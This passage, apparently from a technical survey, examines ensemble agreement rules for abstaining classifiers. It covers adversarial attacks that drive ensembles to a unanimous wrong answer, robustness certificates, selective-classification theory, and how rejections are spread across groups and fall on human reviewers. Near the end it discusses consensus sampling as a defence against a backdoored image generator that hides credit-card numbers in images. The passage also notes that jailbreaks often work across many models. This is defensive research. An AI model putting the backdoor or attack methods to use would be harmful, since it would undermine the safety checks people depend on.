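| Attack, limit 0.3 | 0 / 5.5 / 94.5 | 0.1 / 35.5 / 64.4 | 0 / 100 / 0 |

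Requiring unanimity worked very well on ordinary and unfamiliar images, rejecting every picture of clothing but few digits. But under a joint attack on the networks' combined scores, at the usual attack limit for MNIST, all 16 networks agreed on a wrong digit for 94.5% of images.

The contrast was even sharper on CIFAR-10. The unanimous ensemble rejected 59.8% of ordinary photographs. Of those attacked with a limit of 0.05, it rejected only 14.8% and misclassified 85.0%. The attack made the networks agree more often than they did on ordinary photographs. The code ensemble with no corrections rejected 65.2% of attacked photographs and misclassified 25.3%.

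Code members solve different tasks, which may explain why they resisted attacks better. The comparison probably overstates their advantage somewhat, because the last step, which converts bits to a class, has no useful gradient, so Fentham and colleagues replaced it with a trained network to attack the system. An attack aimed at the specific bits that must change might succeed more often, as such attacks did against the specialists described earlier.

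The adversarially trained network's perfect record needs similar caution. A standard attack is designed only to produce a wrong answer, while an adaptive attack would also have to raise the network's confidence in that answer. The network achieved its record at a limit of 0.05 by rejecting all the attacked digits, including the many that the ensembles classified correctly. An attacker who only wants to block answers could therefore succeed every time with a tiny perturbation.

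On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the three systems can be compared at nearly equal coverage:

| System and setting | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|
| Code, up to two corrections | 72.8% | 6.1% |
| Voting, threshold of 80% | 72.0% | 9.2% |
| Adversarially trained network, threshold of 0.6 | 74.5% | 14.0% |

All three do much worse than the single network from *SelectiveNet*, which had a selective error of 0.63% at 75% coverage. That network was already a stronger classifier, with 93% accuracy on all images compared with 79% for the voting ensemble. Improving one network can evidently raise accuracy on ordinary images more than adding 15 weaker ones.

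### The price of more members

An ensemble's computation grows in proportion to its number of members, even if they run in parallel to save time. A 5-of-5 system can stop at the first disagreement, but this saves computation only on inputs it rejects, because every answer requires all five members. Partly for this reason, Valeriano, Kohan Marzagão and colleagues' *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare* (2025) uses a confidence threshold rather than ensemble consensus.

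Adding networks to an ensemble may also improve accuracy very little. When Fentham and colleagues doubled their digit system from 16 to 32 networks and allowed the maximum number of corrections, correct answers rose from 99.14% to 99.35%, but wrong answers also rose, from 0.40% to 0.50%. The larger system did become much better at rejecting noise and somewhat better at rejecting clothing.

### Who gets rejected, and who gets wrong answers

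In the hospital study, the 5-of-5 rule rejected about 46% of the patients who died but only 27% of those who survived. These rates follow from the shares of deaths among all patients and among those who received a prediction, which imply that 42% of the rejected patients died. Per 100 patients, the rule correctly predicted 11 of the 31 deaths, missed 6 and referred the other 14. Logistic regression correctly predicted 17 and missed 14.

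Rejecting more inputs can also widen accuracy gaps between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested single networks on five image and text datasets. In one task, the network judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the researchers grouped the examples by the correct answer and by whether the text contained negation words. When the network answered only the half of the inputs it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the second-worst, widening the gap from 12 points to 20.

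When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of faces, accuracy on the worst group fell as the network abstained more. This happens when a network is more confident in its errors than in its correct answers. Suppose it gets 40 of 100 people in a group right and 60 wrong. If it then rejects 30 of the correct answers and 20 of the errors, its accuracy on the remaining 50 is 20%, down from 40% on the whole group.

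Such errors often come from a misleading shortcut. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube in X-rays and miss untreated patients. Jones and colleagues did not test consensus rules, but ensemble members trained on the same X-rays could all learn this shortcut and agree on the wrong answer. In their experiments, training the networks to be similarly accurate on every group largely solved the problem, but it required group labels for the training data.

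Abstentions may also be concentrated in certain groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models tend to be less certain about groups with little training data. A human then decides their cases without the model's help more often, which could be better or worse for them depending on who decides.

### The people who receive the rejected cases

Sadib and colleagues tested a cautious system that recommended a biopsy, suggested that none was needed, or sent the image to a radiologist. It referred an image if the networks disagreed too much or if their averaged probability was neither high nor low enough. The system suggested no biopsy for only 14 of 3,574 malignant images (0.4%), but radiologists had to review 31% of all images.

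The 31% referral rate depends on an unusual mix of patients, since 71% of the images were malignant. The system referred 20% of the malignant images and, by subtraction, about 60% of the benign ones. At those rates, it would refer about 58% of images to radiologists in a clinic where 5% of lumps are malignant.

The workload can also rise when the data change. The system referred 83.7% of 614 images from another collection. This test used a stricter disagreement threshold, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 31%, but it is still far above the 50% of original images that the threshold was designed to refer on disagreement alone.

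The cases a system leaves to people are often the difficult ones. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a system for images of the digestive tract raised its accuracy from 68% to 85% by answering only a quarter of the cases, mainly images that were clearly normal. Experts still had to examine the other 75%, which contained most of the abnormalities.

Chow's rule gives every abstention the same penalty, but the burden of human review depends on how busy the reviewers are. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models referred cases as a queue, in which each new case can delay others. Under this model, the system should answer more cases itself when the queue is long. However, a change in the data can both lengthen the queue and make the system's own answers less reliable. An attacker could also fill the queue deliberately, since changing one member's answer is enough to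 break unanimity and have a case referred.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) notes that they make more when overworked. The drawbacks of abstaining therefore include the reviewer's chance of error as well as the time spent. In the hospital study, the ensemble was wrong about 35% of the patients on whom its members split four to one. If doctors were also wrong about 35% of those patients, referring them would not reduce the total number of errors, even if the doctors had time to spare.

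## What can be proved about answering only on agreement

A certificate proves that no perturbation up to a stated size can cause a stated failure on a given input. This is stronger evidence of safety than a failed attack, after which a better attack might still succeed. Other proofs, about learning, bound how often a rule based on agreement can err on unseen inputs. All of these proofs rest on assumptions that ordinary ensembles rarely meet.

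### Three definitions of robustness

*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) defines robustness separately for each way of combining members. Let x be an input with true class t, and let x′ be any input within distance ε of x.

- An ensemble is unanimity-robust at x if there is no x′ for which all members choose the same wrong class.
- It is majority-robust at x if there is no x′ for which more than half of the members choose the same wrong class.
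- It is averaging-robust at x if the class with the highest average score is t for every x′.

Majority-robustness implies unanimity-robustness, since a unanimous wrong answer is also a majority for that answer. Averaging-robustness implies it too. Suppose an ensemble is averaging-robust at x, but all n members choose the same wrong class u for some x′. If zᵢ(c) is the score that member i gives class c for x′, then

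zᵢ(u) > zᵢ(t) for every member i

Adding the n inequalities and dividing by n gives

mean of zᵢ(u) > mean of zᵢ(t)

The average therefore ranks u above t, which contradicts the assumption. The proof works for softmax values and for raw scores.

The converse does not hold. Suppose two of three members assign 0.6 to t and 0.4 to u, while the third assigns 0.01 to t and 0.99 to u. The average favours u, but the members disagree, so a unanimity rule abstains. If the values for t and u are swapped, the average is right and the majority is wrong. An averaging certificate therefore proves nothing about majority voting.

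A unanimity certificate rules out a wrong answer, but the ensemble may still reject the input. The certificate can hold even when the members disagree on the unperturbed input.

Proving that the ensemble keeps giving the right answer requires more. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a majority vote cannot change within the ball if more than half of the members keep the same verdict throughout it. The same counting argument applies to a k-of-n rule without a confidence threshold, if k is more than half of n. If k members provably keep the right class throughout the ball, the ensemble always answers correctly there. If only n − k + 1 do, it never answers wrongly but may abstain. The 5-of-5 rule therefore needs five such members to guarantee a correct answer and one to rule out a wrong answer.

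### Certificates for ten digit classifiers

A verifier looks for a counterexample, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, and the property holds throughout the ball if the verifier can prove that none exists there. Jonas and Evans first tried an exact verifier on two very small MNIST networks, but it became too slow for larger ones. They then used a faster method that computes a region containing every output the network could produce from the ball. If the right class has the highest score everywhere in that region, the network is robust. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the region also contains outputs that the network cannot produce.

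The members were trained to resist perturbations of different digits, with one digit per member in the ensemble of ten and two in the ensemble of five. The table gives results for perturbations with an L∞ limit of 0.1, except for the last two columns, which are for unperturbed digits.

| System | Certified | Wrong answers | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, trained to resist perturbations of every digit | 72.7% | 5.0% | none |
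| Two networks, unanimity | 77.3% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Five networks, unanimity | 84.1% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| Ten networks, unanimity | 85.4% | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Ten networks, averaging | 85.6% | 1.5% | none |

For the unanimity rows, Jonas and Evans checked each member separately and counted a digit as certified if at least one member was robust on it. For averaging, they merged the ten networks into one large network and verified it. By the proof above, the averaging certificates also hold for unanimity, so the ten networks are unanimity-robust on at least 85.6% of the digits.

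The two figures in the rise from 72.7% to 85.4% measure different guarantees. A certificate for the single network means that it classifies every permitted version of the digit correctly, while a certificate for the ten networks under unanimity means only that they never agree on a wrong digit. The ten networks probably could not meet the stronger guarantee on many digits. The member trained on 3s was certifiably robust on 8.5% of all test digits, about the share it would reach if it were robust on 84% of the 3s and no other digits. Outside that 8.5%, there is no proof that this member keeps the right class, and one dissenting member is enough to break unanimity.

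The same division of labour explains why Jonas and Evans could certify almost no digits for majority voting by checking members one at a time. A majority of five needs three members that are robust on the same digit, but the training provided only one. This explanation fits the figures for the five networks. One of them was certifiably robust on 16.7% of the digits, and five times that share is 83.5%, close to the 84.1% for unanimity.

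These results show that deliberate specialisation can protect against a wrong consensus, but not that networks trained in the ordinary way have separate weaknesses. The perturbations were only a third of the usual size for MNIST, and Jonas and Evans acknowledge that their methods can so far handle only tiny models.

### Choosing members with a verifier

Verification can also help a developer decide which networks to combine. Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in the randomness of their training, and split them into two ensembles of five. They picked 200 images that all ten networks classified correctly. For each image and each pair of networks in an ensemble, a verifier searched the ball around the image for a perturbed image that both networks misclassify.

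A pair's mutual error score is the share of images for which such a joint error exists. A network's uniqueness score is one minus its average mutual error score with the other members. The method improves an ensemble by repeatedly replacing a member that has a low uniqueness score with a spare network that would score higher.

At a perturbation limit of 0.02, uniqueness scores ranged from 88.4% to 92.1% in the first ensemble and from 96.8% to 98.9% in the second, so chance differences in training can matter a good deal. Replacing either of the two least unique members of the first ensemble with a network from the second made the ensemble clearly more robust on 200 other test digits and changed its ordinary accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

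Some of this improvement may not come from diversity. A network that is hard to fool on its own shares few errors with other networks, so individual robustness also raises its uniqueness score. Errors count as joint even when the two networks choose different wrong classes, in which case a consensus rule would abstain.

The study's most useful result for consensus rules may be its comparison of the verifier with joint attacks. Amir and colleagues ran the verifier and three gradient attacks on pairs of networks for digits and for pictures of clothing. In 108,000 searches, the verifier found joint errors in 49,978 and the best attack in 27,703. On digits alone, the attack found only a third of the joint errors (5,574 of 16,826). The attacks were variants of the fast gradient sign method, so stronger ones would probably miss fewer.

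Pairs of networks are much easier to verify than whole ensembles. On MNIST, about 1% of the searches on pairs timed out, compared with 35% of those on all five networks, even though each five-network search was allowed 24 hours. These networks had only 30 hidden units.

### Larger ensembles and other certificates

Exact verification of whole ensembles was still difficult in 2025. Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025), in *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles*, tested what happens when one of five MNIST networks fails. When they replaced it with a network trained without three of the ten digits, the accuracy of the averaged prediction fell by at most 0.16%. They also used a verifier to search for inputs on which the failure would change the ensemble's answer. Averaging adds only one layer to the combined network, whereas majority voting requires the verifier to check many possible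 splits of the votes. Even with averaging, the verifier ran short of memory on the more complex designs, although none of the networks had much more than 50,000 weights.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* divides the work of verification among several processors. This may help here, since an averaging ensemble can be verified as one larger network.

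Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the weights altogether. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the top class has a probability p of more than one half. In the standard version of the method, the answer then stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 length below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

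where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this radius is 0.58, a third of the 1.74 that the usual L∞ limit for CIFAR-10 allows.

Sadig and colleagues extended this method to weighted averages of several networks and produced certificates on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet as well as MNIST. The system abstains if it cannot establish that p is above one half. Because it estimates p from a sample, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

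These certificates cover the weighted average, but the argument from averaging to unanimity still applies. If the certified class is right, the weighted average favours it on more than half of the noisy copies of any input within the certified radius. The members cannot all prefer the same wrong class on those copies, so a system that answered only when all members agreed on one class for more than half of the copies would never answer wrongly within that radius. It might abstain often, because noise also makes members disagree.

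Training members on separate data allows a different kind of certificate. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) covers attackers who change training labels. Each member of a partition ensemble trains on its own part of the data, so one changed label affects only one member. If no member would otherwise support a particular wrong class, an attacker must change at least one label in each of k parts to make a k-of-n rule return it. The 2026 method tightens such bounds by examining the networks, since one changed label often doesn't change a member's answer. Members that all train on the same records, like those of Salman and colleagues, have no such protection.

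### Answering only where every consistent rule agrees

All of these certificates concern particular inputs near known examples. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) asked whether a learner could guarantee that it would never err on any input while still answering some.

The learner starts from a fixed class of candidate rules, called hypotheses, and assumes that one of them is the true rule. The hypotheses that classify every training example correctly form the "version space". The learner answers only if all hypotheses in the version space agree on the input.

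Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rule labels them "low" below some unknown boundary and "high" above it. If the training examples are 0.1 and 0.4 (low) and 0.6 and 0.9 (high), every boundary between 0.4 and 0.6 fits them. The learner answers "low" up to 0.4 and "high" from 0.6, and abstains in between.

A learner that answers only when all hypotheses in the version space agree never answers wrongly, because the true rule fits the training data and so is one of those hypotheses. The proof doesn't require errors to be independent, and it holds for any new input, including one chosen by an adversary or one that looks nothing like the training data.

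No rule that is guaranteed never to err can answer more inputs than the rule of answering only on agreement. If a rule answered an input on which two hypotheses in the version space disagree, either could be the true one, so the answer might be wrong. The best possible coverage under this guarantee is therefore the probability that a new input falls outside the region of disagreement, as *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) also states.

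### When coverage grows and when it stays at zero

More training data shrinks the version space, so coverage can only rise. With m examples spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the gap around the boundary has an average width of about 2/m. For any finite class of N hypotheses, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (N · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, this guarantees a coverage of 30% after 1,000 examples, 93% after 10,000 and 99.3% after 100,000.

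A learner that instead picks any hypothesis in the version space and always answers has, with the same probability, an error rate of at most (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m. After 10,000 examples that is 0.1%. In the worst case, eliminating this 0.1% error rate may mean rejecting several percent of inputs. By Chow's rule, that is worthwhile only if an error is far worse than an abstention. El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that, for some classes, the rejection rate's dependence on N itself, rather than on its logarithm, is unavoidable. For a network with millions of adjustable weights, N is so large that the bound on the rejection rate guarantees nothing.

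For infinite hypothesis classes, coverage can stay at zero no matter how much data there is. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the hypotheses are straight lines in a plane, and the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, one for each class. A new point between two neighbouring training examples on an arc sticks out beyond the straight line joining them, so some line can separate it from the rest of its arc while still classifying every training example correctly. This is true of every new point, so the learner always abstains.

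*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* describes the general condition.

In that 2023 paper, the best coverage a learner can guarantee without knowing where inputs come from depends on the "star number" of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which some hypothesis in the class has, for each input, another hypothesis that differs from it on that input and no other in the set. The star number is two for boundaries on a line but infinite for straight lines in a plane, because a line can separate any one point on an arc from the rest, however many there are.

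The two arcs are an unusually bad case. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that coverage for linear classifiers approaches 100% as the amount of data grows, if the inputs come from a mixture of normal distributions. But their bound on coverage worsens so quickly with the number of input values that it is useless for images with 784 pixels.

The learner can test for agreement without listing all the hypotheses. For linear classifiers, it makes two copies of the training set, adds the new input to each with a different label, and checks whether a linear classifier can fit each copy. If both labels fit, it abstains. A large neural network can usually fit either label for one extra image, so the same test would make it abstain on almost every input.

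### Five networks are a small sample

The theorem requires all the hypotheses in the version space, but a trained ensemble uses only a few. In the number example, suppose five members have boundaries between 0.49 and 0.51 and the true boundary is 0.58. All five wrongly classify 0.55 as "high". The theoretical learner would have abstained, because the full version space also contains the boundary at 0.58.

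Even a perfectly representative sample would leave many errors. Suppose the true boundary, the boundaries of n members and a new input are all independent and spread evenly over the gap. The members agree on the input with probability 2/(n + 1). When they agree, they are wrong with probability

1 / (n + 2)

Five members therefore agree on a third of these inputs, and one in seven of those answers is wrong. Reducing the error rate within the gap to 1% would take 98 members. Adding members reduces errors far more slowly than the exponential rate Salman and colleagues expected, although errors are still rare overall if the gap is narrow.

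Real ensemble members are not a representative sample either, because the same training method tends to find similar solutions. The true rule may also lie outside the class. In the hospital study, two patients with identical records could have different outcomes, so no rule based on the records would always be right.

Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) addressed this second problem in *Agnostic Selective Classification*. Even without a perfect hypothesis, a learner can match the best one in the class on the inputs it answers, and under certain conditions it rejects a smaller share of inputs as the data grows. The learner must find the hypothesis with the fewest training errors, which can take an impractical amount of computation, so they used an approximation in practice. The guarantee is also weaker, because the best hypothesis may itself often be wrong.

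### Arbitrary test inputs

The agreement rule is safe on any input, but it may reject nearly all inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond Perturbations* that a learner can keep both errors and unnecessary rejections low, even if an adversary chooses the test inputs, provided the learner sees a batch of them before deciding which to answer.

The learner needs the batch because an adversary who knows the classifier can find one input that it gets wrong and submit it over and over. A rule fixed in advance either rejects that input or errs every time. With the whole batch, the learner can notice that something is suspicious. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works for two classes as follows:

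1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, reject the inputs on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The final system answers only where h and all the classifiers the algorithm has found agree. This is a unanimity rule, but the algorithm deliberately searches for members that disagree, whereas an ordinary ensemble relies on chance to produce disagreement. Each new member removes more than a share ε of the batch, so the search can add at most 1/ε members. To find a new member, the algorithm trains a classifier on the original examples and the accepted test inputs, labelling each of those inputs with the opposite of h's answer. Țifrea and colleagues use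 a similar idea when they train ensemble members on arbitrary labels.

When the algorithm stops, the system answers at most a share ε of the batch wrongly. If it made more errors than that, the search in step 2 would have found the true rule or something better, because the true rule agrees with h on the training data and disagrees with it on all of those errors. The algorithm would then have continued. It also rarely rejects ordinary inputs, because it never rejects a training example and ordinary test inputs come from the same distribution.

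If there are n training examples and n test inputs, both rates are at most

ε = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 5.9%, and the algorithm needs at most 16 additional classifiers. The 5.9% counts wrong answers as a share of the whole batch. If the system rejects most of the batch, the selective error can be much higher.

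Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in general. The sum of the two rates can't fall faster than √(d/n), whereas the error in ordinary learning falls roughly as d/n. If noise makes even the best hypothesis wrong on a fraction η of inputs, the guarantee can't be better than order √η, so 1% noise can mean errors and rejections of around 10%, up to a constant factor.

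Experiments on handwritten letters tested a simplified version of the method. In one, the test set repeated letters that the classifier got wrong. In another, it mixed capitals with lower-case letters, the kind used in training. The method was accurate on the letters it classified, and most of those it rejected were the repeated errors or the capitals.

### Injected inputs in a stream

Many systems have to answer each input as it arrives rather than in batches. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) studied a stream of T inputs. Most come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary can insert others. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label, but never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted. Every wrong answer counts as an error, while an abstention counts as one only if the input came from the distribution.

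Earlier work had shown that a learner who knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can keep the total number of errors on the order of d² · log T. Edelman and Goel proved that without this knowledge, the total can be on the order of √T even for a class with a VC dimension of 1. Ignoring constants, a million inputs could then lead to 1,000 errors instead of about 20.

Their proof divides the stream into about √T blocks that look alike. Only one block contains ordinary inputs, and the learner can't tell which, so abstaining on an input counts as an error with probability about 1/√T. In each block, roughly one in √T of the possible inputs is positive, and earlier blocks don't reveal which, so answering "negative" is about equally risky. Whatever the learner does, its expected error is of order 1/√T per input, which adds up to order √T over T inputs.

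They also give an algorithm for straight lines in a plane whose total error over T inputs grows no faster than about T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million inputs. The pure agreement rule would never give a wrong answer here, but it would abstain every time on inputs like the two arcs. The new algorithm risks some mistakes, but it answers only when a mistake would greatly reduce a measure of its remaining uncertainty, which limits how many it can make.

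These results apply to simple classes and assume that every label is correct, but they show that an abstaining learner benefits a great deal from knowing what ordinary inputs look like. A rule that only counts votes doesn't use that knowledge.

### Consensus sampling for generative models

Counting votes works poorly for systems that generate text or images, because two models almost never produce exactly the same output. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, instead compare the probabilities that different models assign to the same output. An output is easier to trust if several models could have produced it with similar probability, even if only one of them did.

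The method takes n models, of which it treats s as safe without knowing which ones. In each round, it picks a model at random and draws an output y from it. It keeps y with probability

(mean of the s lowest probabilities that the models give y) / (mean of all n probabilities)

If it has kept nothing after R rounds, it abstains. The table works this out for three models with s = 2.

| Probabilities of the output | Mean of two lowest | Mean of all three | Chance of keeping it |
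|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.1 | 0.133 | 75% |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.167 | 60% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% |

The ensemble never returns an output that only one of the three models could produce. More generally, it can return an output only if at least n − s + 1 models assign it nonzero probability, much as a k-of-n rule needs k supporting members.

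The guarantee applies to any set of unsafe outputs, and nobody has to specify the set in advance:

P(unsafe output) ≤ R · (average risk of the s safest models)

In one round, the method returns a particular output with probability equal to the mean of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it. That mean can't exceed the average over any s models, including the s safest. Summing over all unsafe outputs and R rounds gives the bound. Suppose two models each produce an unsafe output one time in a million and a third always does. With s = 2 and R = 10, the risk is at most 1 in 100,000, whereas picking a model at random gives an unsafe output at least a third of the time.

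The bound doesn't require the models to fail independently, because the average risk of the safest models already includes any weakness they share. The method therefore can't remove a shared weakness. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass safety training and often work on many models.

### The need for overlap

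Safety alone could be achieved by always abstaining, so the method also needs the safe models to overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output. With three models, two of them safe, the probability of abstaining is at most

(1 − overlap/2)^R

With an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 35% after 10 rounds and 1% after 44. But the risk bound is also multiplied by the number of rounds, R, so running more rounds to reduce abstentions weakens the guarantee.

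The overlap between models can become tiny in long outputs. Suppose two models choose each word at random from ten options, nine of which they share. Their overlap is 90% for one word but 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, for 100 words. If the third model gives these texts no probability, the method would need about 52,000 rounds to answer half the time. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. The method is better suited to short, constrained answers, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula.

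In a test of consensus sampling on an image generator with 30 prompts, two sources generated images normally and a third hid a made-up credit card number in each image, which a viewer could not see. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round of sampling and on none with four.

This was close to the easiest possible case. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third source gave their images zero probability. Every ordinary image therefore had a 75% chance of acceptance, as in the second row of the table. Separately developed image models would overlap less and lead to more abstentions. With only 30 prompts, the results are compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 12%.

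### A variant that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) presents a variant that aims to avoid abstentions altogether. If R rounds produce no accepted output, the variant keeps up to s of the rejected candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. It then returns the one whose n − s highest model probabilities have the largest sum. The paper reports that the variant was safer and more useful than the original in its experiments, with similar running time.

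Its risk bound has an additional term:

P(unsafe output) ≤ R · (average risk of the safe models) + P(no output accepted) · P(unsafe output when none was accepted)

The paper treats the additional term as negligible because the probability of accepting nothing falls exponentially with R. But that probability falls quickly only if the models overlap enough. If they barely overlap, the original method would nearly always abstain, and the additional term can be large.

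For example, suppose there are three models and two rounds, the two safe models have almost no overlap, and the third always produces the same unsafe text. The original method almost always abstains. The variant keeps both rejected candidates and returns the one to which some model gives the highest probability. If the unsafe text is among them, the variant returns it, because the third model gives it a probability of 1. The third model supplies at least one of the two candidates with probability 1 − (2/3)², or 56%, so the variant is less safe than picking one of the three models at random, which would return the unsafe text a third of the time.
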